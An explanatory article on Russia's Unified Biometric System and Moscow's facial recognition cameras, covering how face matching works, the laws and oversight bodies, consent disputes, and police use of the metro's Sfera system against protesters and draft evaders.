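# Russia's Unified Biometric System and Moscow's facial recognition network

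## How does the Unified Biometric System differ from Moscow's police cameras?

The Unified Biometric System (EBS, from its Russian initials; some English sources write UBS) is Russia's state database of face images and voice recordings. Banks, public bodies and other organisations use it to confirm people's identities, mainly when providing services remotely. The Center for Biometric Technologies (CBT), a state-controlled company, operates the system, and the federal digital ministry, Mintsifry, oversees it.

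Moscow's camera network, which the city government launched in 2011, is separate from the Unified Biometric System. Since 2020, face recognition software has run on video from a large share of the cameras so that police can look for wanted people in streets, courtyards and the entrances of apartment blocks. Writers on Russian surveillance often treat the two systems together, which is partly justified because both use the same kind of software and are controlled by the state.

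### How software matches faces

A face recognition program finds the face in an image, turns and scales it to a standard position, and passes it to a neural network. The network converts the face into a vector, which is a fixed-length list of numbers, often 128 or 512 of them. Individual numbers don't represent measurements such as the width of the nose. Developers tune the network on a large collection of example photographs so that vectors from pictures of the same person are much closer together than vectors from pictures of different people. Software can convert a voice recording into a vector in the same way.

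The closeness of two vectors is then expressed as a similarity score. A common one is the cosine of the angle between them, which is calculated by multiplying the numbers pair by pair, adding the products, and dividing by the lengths of both vectors. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. For example, using three numbers instead of several hundred, a customer's stored vector might be (0.6, 0.8, 0), and a new picture of the same customer might give (0.8, 0.6, 0). Both have length 1, so the score is 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96. A stranger's picture might give (0, 0.6, 0.8), which scores only 0.48 against the stored vector.

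The operator of a biometric system picks a threshold score, say 0.9, and the software treats anything above it as a match. A higher threshold keeps out more strangers but also turns away more genuine customers who stand in bad light or have grown a beard. Since its launch, the EBS has refused anyone whose score against the stored data is too low, according to The Paypers' *Bank of Russia to collect biometric data to authenticate transactions* (2018). Moscow's police system leaves the last step to a person. *Compulsory and Voluntary Biometrics*, by the legal scholar Mitianov (2024), describes cameras that send a match percentage to an Interior Ministry officer at a control post.

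Authentication is a one-to-one comparison. When a bank customer logs in and looks into the phone's camera, the software compares the new vector with the one on file for that customer. Identification is a one-to-many comparison. When a passenger walks past a camera in the metro, the software compares the unknown face with every face on a watchlist of people the system is set up to find.

This difference affects how often errors occur. If the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, a thief posing as a particular bank customer has a one-in-a-million chance of getting through. When the same software checks a passer-by against a list of N other people, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N, or about 1% for a list of 10,000. If 100,000 people who are not on that list walk past in a day, police get about 1,000 false alerts. These figures are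 illustrative, but false alerts increase with the length of any watchlist and the number of people scanned, so one-to-many systems need stricter thresholds or a careful human check.

Moscow's police cameras identify people, while the EBS does both identification and authentication. A government decree of June 2022 lists both among the system's purposes (Gromova and Ayrapetov, *A Bunch of Government Decrees Regulating the Functioning of the Unified Biometric System*, 2022). Payment by face requires identification when the shopper gives no name or card, because the payment software has to find the right person among everyone who has enrolled. Such payments are now routine. Russians made about 60 million biometric payments in the second quarter of 2025 (Bank of Russia, *Increasing popularity of biometric and QR code payments*, 2025). The difference from the police cameras is that the shopper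 has signed up and is looking into the camera on purpose.

### The two systems side by side

| | Unified Biometric System | Moscow's camera network |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Confirming identity for banking, public services, payments and entry to buildings | City maintenance, traffic, crime investigation, the search for wanted people |
| Whose faces | People who have enrolled | Anyone who passes a camera; police databases supply the faces to search for |
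| Knowing participation | Yes: enrolment requires consent | Not required |
| Operator | Rostelecom from 2018, now the CBT | Moscow's information technology department |
| Who can search | Banks and other authorised organisations, to check a customer; the Interior Ministry and the FSB can request data | City officials and police |

People originally had to take deliberate steps to enrol in the EBS. The legal article *Unified Biometric System* describes the process. The customer visits a bank and signs a consent form. An employee takes face and voice samples, links them to the customer's account in the state login system (the Unified Identification and Authentication System) and sends them to the EBS. The customer can then open an account at a different bank from home by logging in, showing their face to the camera and speaking into the microphone. The system can keep the biometric template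 for up to 50 years, but organisations can use it to identify the person for only three, because faces and voices change.

Bank customers did not always consent as freely as the consent form implied. Riddle Russia's *Biometrics as a Kremlin tool* mentions recurring reports of branches that refused to serve customers or issue them cards unless they gave biometric samples. Even so, these customers knew that the bank was collecting their biometrics and why.

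Mitianov places Moscow's police cameras outside the EBS and calls their use "compulsory" biometrics, meaning processing without a person's consent and in some cases without the person's knowledge. Software from NtechLab, a Russian company with state shareholders, picks faces out of the city's video streams and compares them with Interior Ministry databases, as Riddle Russia explains. Officials also use the cameras to check rubbish collection, yard cleaning, illegal building work and traffic, according to *City Video Surveillance System*, an ICT.Moscow page with city government backing. More than 15,700 municipal and law enforcement employees had access to the video system in April 2023, but ICT.Moscow gives no separate number for those who can run a face search.

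### Which agency does what

The Ministry of Digital Development, Communications and Mass Media (Mintsifry) makes rules for the EBS and supervises it. One of its orders limited the system to face and voice data. The city's own information technology department, rather than Mintsifry, runs Moscow's cameras and buys much of the video as a service from contractors. In October 2022 the city put out six tenders worth over 23.3 billion roubles (about €374 million) to replace expired contracts with new five-year ones, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Moscow government plans to spend over €374m on video surveillance*. The video goes to a data centre that the city also uses for its analysis software.

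The Bank of Russia, the country's central bank, is involved in the EBS because the system began as a banking project, but it has no role in the camera network. It supervised the EBS together with the ministry, told banks to connect their branches by the end of 2021, and issued recommendations in 2019 on how they should protect the samples they collected.

The Interior Ministry, which runs the police, is involved in both systems. Its databases supply the faces that Moscow's software looks for, and its officers receive the results. The ministry and the Federal Security Service (FSB), the domestic security agency, can also request information from the EBS. A government resolution of December 2018 set out the procedure, and the permitted grounds are broad: defence, state security, law enforcement and counter-terrorism. *Unified Biometric System* adds that security agencies can ask the operator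 to block or delete a person's data, and warns that the state could one day use this power to cut people off from services. The advocacy group Human Rights Watch objects that outsiders cannot see when or why the two agencies obtain EBS data. The FSB also has duties in securing the EBS, and Law 572-FZ, the biometrics law of December 2022, expanded them.

### The EBS from 2016 to 2021

The EBS was created because customers could open a first bank account only in person at a branch, a problem that Rostelecom, the state-owned telecoms company, noted when it announced that it would operate the platform. In 2016 the federal government decided to develop biometrics for identifying citizens and verifying electronic transactions, and it soon said it wanted a single national database, according to Biometric Update's *Russia offers carrots to consolidate biometrics systems under government control*.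 That October the central bank, the communications ministry and the financial monitoring agency agreed on an approach to remote identification built around the state login system, according to Bank of Russia's *Banks may launch remote customer identification as early as 2017* (2016).

Commercial collection of biometric data was under way before the central bank announced its plan for a common database in early 2017. Sberbank, a state-owned bank with a huge customer base, had announced its own biometric programme in May 2016, and other banks followed. Law No. 482-FZ of 31 December 2017 gave the central bank's plan a legal basis.

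The Unified Biometric System, which Rostelecom ran, opened on 30 June 2018 at more than 400 bank premises in 140 cities. The Bank of Russia presented enrolment as free and voluntary, and expected remote service to help elderly and disabled customers and increase competition between banks. Online banks had the most obvious interest, and Oliver Hughes, who headed the branchless Tinkoff Bank, welcomed the project in Finextra's *Russian banks demo beta version of unified biometrics system*.

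The Unified Biometric System grew very slowly. The government wanted face images and voice samples from 70 million people, about half the population, by 2024. Human Rights Watch reported that the database held 216,000 entries at the end of 2021, or 0.3% of the target after three and a half years.

Human Rights Watch attributes this to public distrust and to banks that did not want to pay for an unpopular system or share customer data with competitors. Distrust cannot be the whole explanation, since banks were collecting many samples at the same time. Riddle Russia, citing Mintsifry, reports that samples had been collected from 70 million people by the end of 2022, with more than 90% of the data in the banks' own databases. The law made banks join the EBS but did not make them hand over what they had collected, and each request to the system cost a bank 200 roubles, so keeping a private database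 was cheaper.

The state responded by giving people more ways to enrol and more reasons to do so. From 2020, government service centres could upload the data of anyone willing to give it, and the authorities added notary and insurance services and tested remote university exams. In November 2021, President Vladimir Putin said that the state alone should have full responsibility for collecting biometric data. On 30 December 2021, the EBS became a "state system", which gave the government control over the rules of access while Rostelecom remained the operator. A year earlier, Bank of Russia's *Unified Biometric System* (2020) described a draft law with the same purpose, which had just passed its second reading in parliament.

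### How large is Moscow's camera network?

Published counts of Moscow's cameras fall between 2017 and 2019, then rise. Biometric Update's *Moscow upgrading CCTV cameras with facial recognition capabilities* reports 170,000 in 2017, when the city was adding face recognition because police officers could not watch so much video. Two counts from 2019 are lower, at 167,000 in April (Biometric Update's *Moscow’s CCTV network to deploy facial recognition to 70 times more cameras this year*) and 160,000 in June (The Moscow Times, 2019). By October 2022 the mayor's office was reporting 213,000. Different definitions probably explain some of the disagreement. ICT.Moscow splits its own total of 213,000 into 164,000 cameras under city contracts and 49,000 that belong to parks, transport sites, shops and other outside owners, so a count without the second group would be much lower.

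Face recognition spread faster than Moscow's camera network grew. Trials began in August 2017 with 1,000 courtyard cameras. By April 2019 there were 1,500, and the city planned to reach 105,000 by the end of that year. ICT.Moscow confirms 105,000 from the start of 2020. In September 2021, Human Rights Watch's *Russia broad facial recognition use undermines rights* (2021) cited a city government figure of 125,000 cameras under "video analysis", a term that can cover more than faces. For July 2024, *Surveillance of the population*, from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), gives about 230,000 cameras in Moscow, with one third linked to face recognition. That would be roughly 77,000, fewer than in 2020. A cut that large in a growing network would be surprising, so the sources may be counting different things.

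Two camera counts from 2026 also differ. Anton Frolov, a director at the security company RVi Group, told Polina Krachun in an August interview that there were more than 287,000 cameras (Krachun 2026, *Нейросети наблюдают за парками и музеями*, "Neural networks watch over parks and museums"). Dmitry Sablin, a member of parliament for the ruling party, gave a total of more than 325,000 that summer, including over 112,000 at building entrances and 22,000 in courtyards (Moskva News Agency, *Более 120 новых камер видеонаблюдения будет установлено в Филимонковском районе*, "More than 120 new surveillance cameras for Filimonkovsky district"). Neither said how many of the cameras are connected to facial recognition.

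## What did the 2022 law change, and how does Mintsifry oversee the system?

At the start of 2022, the Unified Biometric System (EBS) was legally a state system, but banks still held most of the country's biometrics in their own databases. Parliament passed three relevant laws that year. Law 325-FZ, dated 14 July, required banks to upload biometrics to the EBS. Law 266-FZ, which has the same date and is easily confused with it, amended the general law on personal data and contains nothing about the EBS or transfers from banks. Law 572-FZ, which now governs the system, followed on 29 December.

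### The dispute over consent

In May 2022, before the July laws, the government told at least four large state-owned banks to share their clients' biometrics, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Banks to Share Clients' Biometric Data With the State* (2022), which cites the business daily Kommersant. Officials were still working out how to obtain the clients' consent.

In July, Human Rights Watch objected in *The Russian Government's Advance on Biometric Data* (2022) that a new law would make this consent unnecessary. From March 2023, banks and state agencies would have to enter face images and voice samples into the central database without asking the people concerned, most of whom had been reluctant to let banks share their data with the government. Human Rights Watch does not give the law's number, but its description fits 325-FZ, not 266-FZ.

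According to PLUSworld's *Mintsifra*, Mintsifry replied in August that nobody may collect biometrics without consent or use surveillance cameras as a source, and that banks may import only data they collected with consent. Banks must also notify each client whose data they transfer.

The ministry's reply mostly doesn't address Human Rights Watch's question, which was whether clients who let a bank record their voices had also agreed to the state having the recordings. On that point, the ministry offered only notification. The charge was therefore right about the transfer, but it would be wrong to conclude that banks had collected the samples secretly.

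Law 266-FZ strengthened the right to refuse to provide biometrics. Under its text, nobody has to provide them outside a set of exceptions in the personal data law, and an organisation may not turn away a customer who declines. However, the ban on turning people away applies only where federal law does not require the organisation to obtain consent, so parliament can narrow the protection by passing other laws.

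### What Law 572-FZ kept and replaced

Law 572-FZ of December 2022 still required organisations to move their databases into the EBS, by 30 September 2023, but it replaced transfer without consent with an opt-out. Organisations had to give each person 30 days' notice, during which the person could object. Anyone who missed or ignored the message was added to the state database, so the change made little difference to people who don't read messages from their bank.

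The law allows only face images and voice recordings in the system, as the Mainsky district administration explains in a summary for residents. Because this limit is in a statute, Mintsifry cannot add fingerprints or iris scans by order. The law also forbids forced collection and discrimination against people who refuse, according to Biometric Update's *Russian lawmakers okay legal framework for biometric data collection and processing*. Since January 2024, people have been able to use Gosuslugi, the state services portal, to see when and where their biometrics were registered and to delete them.

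At its first reading in November 2022, the bill's stated aim was to stop "dubious" companies from collecting and storing biometrics, according to AK&M's *The State Duma has supported a bill banning the collection of biometrics* (2022). Under the final law, private organisations can still use face recognition if they have state accreditation. Human Rights Watch (2022) had already reported that this requirement was due to start in March 2022.

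The law made a bigger change to the material that such an organisation may hold. The state keeps the original photographs and recordings in the EBS, and outside systems work with vectors. The nuclear corporation Rosatom, for example, can run its own face checks this way. Its subsidiary Greenatom develops a system called Atom.Bio, which is the single connection between Rosatom's enterprises and the EBS, according to CNews' interview with Greenatom's experts (2026).

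### Who runs the system and who checks it

The Center for Biometric Technologies replaced Rostelecom as operator, but Rostelecom received 49% of the new company at its founding. The federal property agency took 26% and the Bank of Russia 25%, so together they held a majority. The state also controls Rostelecom, so no private owner had a significant founding stake.

Several bodies share the power to make rules and inspect:

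| Body | What it decides or checks |
|---|---|
| Federal government | Issues the general regulation on the EBS by decree |
| Mintsifry | Writes detailed rules for importing and processing samples, accredits outside organisations, supervises the system |
| Bank of Russia | Inspects how financial firms protect biometrics; helps the government choose which services people can use after registering by phone |
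| FSB | Inspects the security of outside authentication systems; receives reports of data leaks |
| Technical protection regulator (FSTEC) | Inspects outside authentication systems alongside the FSB |
| Roskomnadzor, the data protection authority | Reviews new rules on biometric data; keeps a register of leaks |

An outside system needs inspection reports before other companies can use it. According to the Bank of Russia's information letter on Article 16 of Law 572-FZ, a bank that wants to sell face checks as a service applies to the central bank, which examines its security measures and issues an inspection report. For organisations outside finance, the FSB and the technical protection regulator issue the reports.

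None of these bodies is independent of the state, and some have an interest in the system they check. Under Law 266-FZ, new rules on biometric data need the agreement of Roskomnadzor, the data protection authority, which has 30 days to give or withhold it. The law describes the authority as acting independently but also defines it as a federal executive body, and it is subordinate to Mintsifry, the ministry that writes many of those rules. The Bank of Russia is formally separate from the government but is a founding shareholder of the operator. The FSB inspects the EBS and can also request data from it.

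Prosecutors have a small role. prog.world's *What has changed in cybersecurity legislation in February* reports that since February 2023, Roskomnadzor has been able to carry out unscheduled checks after personal data leaks onto the internet, if the prosecutor's office agrees. These checks come too late to prevent the leak, and both bodies are part of the state.

Parliament added fines in December 2023 through Law 589-FZ. A bank or service centre that breaks the rules for placing or updating biometrics in the EBS can be fined 500,000 to 1 million roubles, and the responsible official can be fined 100,000 to 300,000, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Law No. 589-FZ establishing liability for the illegal placement*. The law also raised the fines for processing personal data without the required written consent. For companies, these are 300,000 to 700,000 roubles, according to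 an official notice from the town of Novodvinsk. Digital Policy Alert gives a higher range of 500,000 to 1.5 million, perhaps because it includes repeat offences.

A fine of 1 million roubles (about $12,600 at the July 2026 exchange rate) could hurt a small lender, but a large bank would barely notice a single one. The risk of losing accreditation or failing an inspection probably matters more to a large bank.

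### How a face payment works

Shoppers must register before they can pay by face, either in person at a bank or with the phone app Gosuslugi Biometriya. When lawmakers approved the app in late 2021, the Bank of Russia said users would need a verified account on the state portal and a biometric international passport. According to *О биометрии и Единой биометрической системе* (2024, "On biometrics and the Unified Biometric System"), a promotional brochure, registering at a bank gives access to every EBS service, while registering with the app is enough for basic ones such as metro fares, office entry and inexpensive purchases.

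The EBS stores the shopper's photograph in encrypted form. The shopper also has to link the payment service to a bank account to fund purchases.

The shopper looks into the camera on the payment terminal. The software first runs a liveness check, which tests whether the camera sees a living person or an imitation such as a photograph, a mask or a deepfake. It then searches for a match among the people who have enrolled. If it finds one, the payment system passes the request to the shopper's bank, which approves or declines it as it would a card payment. If there is no match, the shopper has to pay another way.

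The average biometric payment was about 750 roubles, or roughly $9, according to the operator's October 2026 figures, reported in the news agency Prime's *В ЦБТ рассказали о платежах по биометрии в России в 2026 году* (2026, "The CBT on biometric payments in Russia in 2026"). These are mostly everyday purchases, and a false match costs little compared with one that lets a stranger take out a loan.

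### Why did registrations jump from 7 million to 55 million?

In August 2025, the EBS had just over 7 million people registered. In October 2026, Tatyana Skvortsova, head of Mintsifry's digital identification department, put the number at 55 million, Tatyana Samusenko reported in Rossiyskaya Gazeta. If both figures count the same thing, about 48 million people registered in 14 months, or more than 110,000 a day. Skvortsova did not explain the increase.

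Some of the growth is real, because banks have been working hard to sign up clients. VTB, a large state-owned bank, had registered 7 million clients by July 2026, or one in five, and expected about 10 million by the end of the year, according to NewsProm. Its staff visit clients at home and collect biometrics in airport departure halls. But sign-ups at VTB's rate don't come close to explaining the national figure. If banks had persuaded one in five adults across the country, the total would be about 23 million.

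Transfers from banks are the most obvious explanation for the rest. At the end of 2022, samples from some 70 million people were held, mostly in bank databases. If these went into the EBS, a total of 55 million is roughly what one would expect after removing duplicates, poor samples and people who objected. But the transfer deadline was September 2023, almost two years before the count of 7 million, so transfers can explain the jump only if many arrived very late or that count left them out.

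It seems more likely that the definition of "registered" changed. Officials could apply the word to at least three groups: people who gave samples at a bank for the EBS, people who used the phone app, and people whose old bank samples went into the system. A count of the first group would be much smaller than a count of all three. No official has confirmed the change, but the payment figures also suggest it.

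According to Prime, the number of biometric payments rose from 33.1 million in 2024 to 195.6 million in 2025. In the first half of 2026 it was 99.6 million, about half the 2025 total and fewer than two payments per registered person. The second-quarter figure was 55.2 million, fewer than the roughly 60 million that the Bank of Russia counted in the same quarter of 2025, though the two institutions may count differently. So payments were nearly flat while registrations supposedly grew almost eightfold. If tens of millions of people had signed up to pay by face, payments should have risen more.

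Growth may have resumed since. CNews' *532 улыбки в минуту* (2026, "532 smiles a minute") reports Sberbank's payment rate for the third quarter, which would add up to about 70 million payments that quarter. Totals also depend on what is counted. Skvortsova's figure of 450 million "transactions" includes scooter rental and remote orders of energy drinks. Vladislav Svyatik, a deputy head of the CBT, put face payments alone at more than 400 million since 2022, according to Moskva News Agency's *Более 400 млн транзакций с помощью распознавания лица совершено в РФ* ("More than 400 million face recognition transactions in Russia").

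### Is registration voluntary?

The law lets most Russian citizens refuse biometrics, delete their data, and pay by card. The brochure describes biometrics as an additional way to get a service wherever the EBS is used.

Since January 2025, foreigners have had to register their biometrics in the EBS to get a Russian SIM card, which makes registration a condition of service despite the consent form. A migrant worker can refuse, but then has no legal way to buy a Russian phone number, and it is hard to use a bank account or find work in Moscow without one.

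Law 41-FZ requires microlenders, which make small short-term loans, to identify new remote clients through the state login system and the EBS, according to the Association of Banks of Russia's *Вопросы в целях исполнения Закона № 41-ФЗ* (2025, "Questions on implementing Law No. 41-FZ"). The rule covers only remote applications, so someone who refuses can still apply in person at a lender with an office, but online-only lenders have no such alternative.

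The microlenders have had trouble with the rule. In June 2026 most of them were still assessing or setting up a connection, according to Prime's summary of a Vedomosti report. By August a financial industry council was asking the central bank to let microlenders identify borrowers by face alone, without the voice sample, BFM reported.

Age checks are less coercive so far. Customers at about 200,000 parcel pickup points can prove their age with biometrics through MAX, a messenger that the state promotes. Skvortsova said that people had used the biometric system to order energy drinks more than 15,000 times. That is a very small number for a country of Russia's size, which suggests that nearly all buyers still prove their age some other way. The biometric option would become a problem if shops or delivery companies stopped accepting passports.

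There are plans to bring biometrics into schools, where parents would have to consent on behalf of their children. A family that objects to a school's entry system can't change schools as easily as it can change banks, so the scheme would be voluntary only if pupils could keep using an ordinary pass without trouble.

People whose data came from banks may be the largest group in the EBS. If transfers account for most of the 55 million, then most registered people took no step to join and were included because they did not object within 30 days. The law treats this as sufficient, but it is weak evidence that they wanted to be registered, so the total is a poor measure of public support.

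Polls conflict on how Russians view biometrics. In 2023 VCIOM, a state-owned pollster, found that 32% had a negative attitude to biometrics and 26% a positive one. In November 2026 CNews reported a survey by the loan marketplace Sravni in which more than 60% viewed biometrics positively for arranging financial services online. Opinion may well have improved as face payments became familiar. But Sravni asked about a convenience, which tends to draw more favourable answers than a question about biometrics in general, and it had signed a cooperation agreement with the CBT a month earlier. In another 2026 survey, cited by NewsProm, 70% were ready to use biometrics, but it covered only residents of large cities aged 18 to 65.

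### Does the EBS reduce fraud?

Officials argue that biometrics are safer than the alternatives. In October 2026, Zulfia Kakhrumanova, a deputy governor of the Bank of Russia, called them the most protected method of identification, RIA Novosti reported. The argument is reasonable, since a thief can steal a password or use a scan of someone else's passport remotely, whereas the EBS checks for a living face that matches the stored one. Svyatik went further and claimed "zero fraud" across the services he described, from payments to the sale of age-restricted goods.

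The claim is hard to assess because it comes from the operator, and Svyatik gave no figures for attempted fraud, disputed payments or false matches. Some fraud could also have gone undetected. Most payments are small, so criminals have little reason to attack them, and an absence of fraud at supermarket tills would not show that the system is ready to protect large loans.

The claim that the system is convenient is easier to support, since people keep using its payment service when they could use cards. Remote banking, the system's original purpose, remains a small part of its use. Svyatik counted about 400,000 bank accounts opened remotely over several years, fewer than one for every hundred people now registered.

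The brochure's main assurances about data security are that the original samples never leave the system and that the database holds no names, addresses or tax numbers. Storing names separately helps because a thief who copied only the biometric database would have faces without identities. It helps less if the thief also gets into the state login system, which connects each sample to an account, and it doesn't protect people from the state, which controls both systems.

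The brochure also calls vectors "depersonalised". This is misleading, since a vector's only use is to recognise a particular person, and anyone with compatible software and a photograph could try to match the two. Law 266-FZ requires an organisation to report a harmful leak to the data protection authority within 24 hours, and the results of its internal investigation within 72 hours. People can't replace their faces as they would a leaked password, which is a reason to be cautious about keeping so many samples in one place.

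## How has Moscow's network been used against protesters and draft evaders?

After a protest, Moscow police can use face recognition to search recorded video from street and courtyard cameras and work out who took part. In the metro, Sfera ("Sphere") compares passengers with a watchlist and alerts officers to a match while the person is still in the station. Police relied mostly on recorded video against the 2021 demonstrators. In 2022 they began using Sfera to stop government critics before they could protest. They have also used face recognition to find men for the army.

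### What happens when Sfera finds a match

Sfera's lists have included people who were not suspected of a crime, although Andrei Kichigin, the metro's head of security, said that the cameras check only people in law enforcement databases (Moscow Department of Transport's *900 suspects detained with the help of Moscow Metro’s face recognition system* (2021)). *The stalker state* (2023), by OVD-Info, a Russian group that monitors political arrests, quotes a court ruling that cites two officers' testimony that Sfera listed a woman for taking part in a rally. She had been fined 50,000 roubles for "discrediting" the armed forces, an administrative offence.

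When detainees sued, Moscow's transport department refused to disclose the legal status of people on the lists, so it is unclear who can add a name, on what grounds, and how long it stays there.

OVD-Info's *How the Russian state uses cameras against protesters* (2022) found from case files that many of the photographs used for matching come from passports, including expired ones. Police also photograph protesters at police stations, sometimes by force, but by January 2022 OVD-Info had found no documented case of officers using such a picture for a match. Matches can also come from press photographs. A lawyer at the digital rights group Roskomsvoboda told the International Press Institute (IPI) that Sfera flagged the activist Mikhail Shuliman in 2021 using a picture from a 2012 article about an attack on him.

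When a passenger on the watchlist walks through the ticket gates, Sfera notifies police within seconds (Moscow Department of Transport's *Moscow Metro's video analytics system helped to detect 1032 people* (2021)). According to police testimony collected by OVD-Info, a human operator passes the alert to officers nearby. At 19:44 on 30 September 2022, an operator reported that someone resembling a man on the list was walking through a metro entrance hall. Officers detained him two minutes later on the platform at Krasnye Vorota station. He had been on the list since 16:59 on 21 September, the day President Putin announced a mobilisation for the war in Ukraine.

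Officers can see photographs on a handheld device. According to Masri's *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent*, a Reuters investigation from March 2023, police stopped Sergei Pinchuk, a courier, in May 2022, and he saw about ten pictures of himself, apparently taken by metro cameras on different dates. If he was right, the system keeps images of past journeys, at least for people on the list.

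Some police files also give a similarity score. Dmitry Ivanov, who ran a student protest channel on Telegram, scored 77.87% while wearing a medical mask. The score measures how closely the faces match, not the probability that police had the right man. A lawyer at Roskomsvoboda told OVD-Info that no rule sets a minimum score for police to act.

Officers take the person to a police room in the metro and often on to a police station. Police held the people Masri interviewed for between 10 minutes and 18 hours. At least 12 of them signed a promise not to protest or a confirmation that police had warned them. Police charged none of them, but some described violence. Pinchuk said a detective pushed him into a wall and grabbed him by the neck. Andrey Chernyshov, a bank employee, said officers kept him handcuffed overnight and used a stun gun on him when he asked them to loosen the cuffs.

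### Who supplies the software?

Moscow's 2022 contracts name four face recognition products, Masri found:

- FindFace, from NtechLab
- Luna Platform, from VisionLabs, which belongs to the mobile operator MTS
- FaceSDK, from Tevian, a company founded by staff of Moscow State University
- Kipod, from the Belarusian company Synesis, which is under Western sanctions

ICT.Moscow's *Face Recognition in the City Video Surveillance System* says the city's system uses four algorithms together, but doesn't say what happens when their results differ.

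It is less clear which companies supply Sfera itself. In December 2022 the transport department said that Sfera used VisionLabs technology. A VisionLabs executive told Reuters that the company supplied Moscow through a third party, and that he knew of no use of its technology in the metro except in Face Pay, the voluntary fare system. NtechLab said the metro had stopped using its software by 2022. Masri could not establish what other technology Sfera uses.

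### How many alerts are false?

On a network as busy as the metro, false alerts can far outnumber correct ones. In a hypothetical example, software that checks a million passengers a day against 10,000 faces makes 10 billion comparisons. Even one error per 10 million comparisons would produce about 1,000 false alerts a day.

Suppose 50 people on the list also travel that day and the software spots 45 of them. Police then receive 1,045 alerts, of which about 4% are correct. If the software instead makes one error per billion comparisons, police receive only about 10 false alerts, and 82% of all alerts are correct. An officer who doesn't know the error rate can't tell whether an alert is strong evidence or almost worthless.

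Neither the city nor the police appear to have published a real error rate for Moscow. Rostec (2026), the state defence corporation that owns part of NtechLab, claims more than 99.9% accuracy for FindFace in the Novosibirsk region but doesn't define accuracy. If the figure meant that one passenger in a thousand set off a false alert, a million passengers would set off 1,000. NtechLab and VisionLabs have done very well in tests by the US standards institute NIST, but laboratory results don't show how the software performs on Moscow's cameras or what match threshold the police have chosen.

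The city's own figures suggest that many alerts produce no result. In 2021 the software identified about 29,800 people from the wanted list, according to ICT.Moscow (which printed "29,800 thousand", evidently a misprint). Police detained 7,000 of them. Even excluding missing people, administrative cases and people about whom police gained useful information, roughly 19,700 matches have no stated outcome. Some may have been false, and in other cases the person may have left before officers arrived.

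### What is known about protesters?

Police used cameras against a lone protester in 2019, in the case that became Glukhin v. Russia. They used them on a much larger scale in 2021, after rallies for the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny. At the Moscow rally of 21 April, officers made few arrests, then visited people at home over the following days. They came to the student Artem Pugachev's dormitory four days after the rally. The evidence in court was city camera footage that showed people walking down a street and froze when he turned towards the camera. He received ten days in jail.

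OVD-Info recorded 454 detentions of this kind across Russia in 2021, of which 363 followed the April rallies. It learned of cases from people who asked it for help, and studied case files and court rulings. Direct proof of face recognition was rare. Only six trial court rulings from that year mentioned anything like it, and in four of those the defence had raised it. OVD-Info mostly inferred the use of face recognition from the number of detentions, remarks by police, and the fact that officers were finding people who were not public figures. This inference is reasonable for the group as a whole, but it doesn't prove how police found each person.

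Large-scale preventive detention began in 2022. On 12 June, the Russia Day holiday, police used facial recognition to detain 43 people in the Moscow metro, according to a count by OVD-Info reported in The Moscow Times' *Dozens Detained Using Moscow's Facial Recognition Tech on Russia Day* (2022). Most were released within hours. The science journalist Asya Kazantseva said police made her write that people who had been detained before should not be in the metro on Russia Day.

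Pyotr Ivanov, a reporter for the independent outlet SOTA, was another of the 43. Police stopped him at the metro entrance while he was travelling through Moscow on his way home to St Petersburg. He told IPI that he had no criminal record or unpaid fines and had not joined any recent protest. The officers knew only that Sfera had flagged him. SOTA recognised the matched photograph from a post on its own Telegram channel about Ivanov's release in March, after police had detained him while he was covering an anti-war demonstration. Police gave no reason for listing him, but the photograph suggests that his reporting had put him on the watchlist.

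OVD-Info counted 141 preventive detentions in 2022. Reuters' *Preventive detentions using facial recognition in 2022* dates most of them: 37 on Victory Day (9 May), 43 on Russia Day, 41 on Flag Day (22 August) and 9 on the day after the mobilisation announcement. At least some of the other 11 were presumably on 30 September, when Putin signed documents to annex four Ukrainian territories.

The cause of a detention is not always certain. The Moscow Times' *Dozens of Moscow Metro Passengers Detained on Russia Flag Day* (2022), published the day after the holiday, reported 33 detentions and attributed only some of them to facial recognition. OVD-Info later counted 41 detentions that day and attributed all of them to facial recognition. More people may have come forward with details, or OVD-Info may have assumed the rest had the same cause.

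By August 2023 OVD-Info knew of at least 595 cases in which the authorities had used face recognition against dissenters. This is probably the sum of the 454 detentions in 2021 and the 141 in 2022, since the figures match exactly. If so, it includes people outside Moscow and many cases where the use of face recognition was inferred. It also leaves out everyone who never contacted OVD-Info or didn't know why police had stopped them, as well as anyone detained after 2022, so the true number could be much higher.

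Masri reviewed more than 2,000 Moscow court cases for Reuters and found that cameras had played an important role in the arrests of hundreds of protesters, most of them in 2021. In most of the cases that relied on surveillance, police had identified people from footage supplied by the city's information technology department, and several case files mentioned a face recognition algorithm (Reuters' *Court cases that used Russian surveillance as evidence*). Courts upheld about 90% of 153 guilty verdicts that defendants appealed.

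Court records miss most preventive detentions because police usually release the person without charge. To study these detentions, Masri interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in the metro. All but one understood from officers that face recognition had flagged them, and at least 14 said officials had mentioned Sfera. Seven said police told them the aim was to keep them from protesting. One man was stopped on his way to the theatre with his wife and children, and a woman was stopped while taking her mother to the doctor.

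Twenty-nine similar accounts, together with the police testimony in OVD-Info's court papers, are strong evidence that police deliberately used Sfera in this way. They can't show how often it happened, because the interviewees were people willing to talk to a foreign news agency. Reuters also took its total of 141 from OVD-Info, so it doesn't independently confirm that number.

Some people left Russia after being stopped repeatedly, including Chernyshov, Pinchuk and the architect Luba Krutenko. Police had detained Krutenko in the metro on Victory Day and told her she was on a list of likely protesters.

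### How do police use the cameras to find men for the army?

The legal position of the men involved varies. Mobilised reservists are men the state called up for the war in autumn 2022. Conscripts are men aged 18 to 30 who owe a year of compulsory service and officially don't fight in Ukraine. A conscript has a legal right to challenge his call-up, but he breaks the law if he ignores a valid summons.

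During the 2022 mobilisation, police detained at least seven men in about a month after the cameras flagged them as draft dodgers, according to Human Rights Watch's *Russia Uses Facial Recognition to Hunt Down Draft Evaders*. Officers took them to a police station and then to an enlistment office. Officials released some who were found ineligible, but told at least two others to go to the front. The cases came from BBC Russian and Telegram channels, so the count covers only men whose stories reached the media.

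In October 2022 the system flagged activist Yulia Zhivtsova as a draftee. She said it had used a picture that police took after detaining her at an anti-war protest. If that is right, the software identified her correctly and the mistake was in the list it checked her against, so better face matching would not have helped her.

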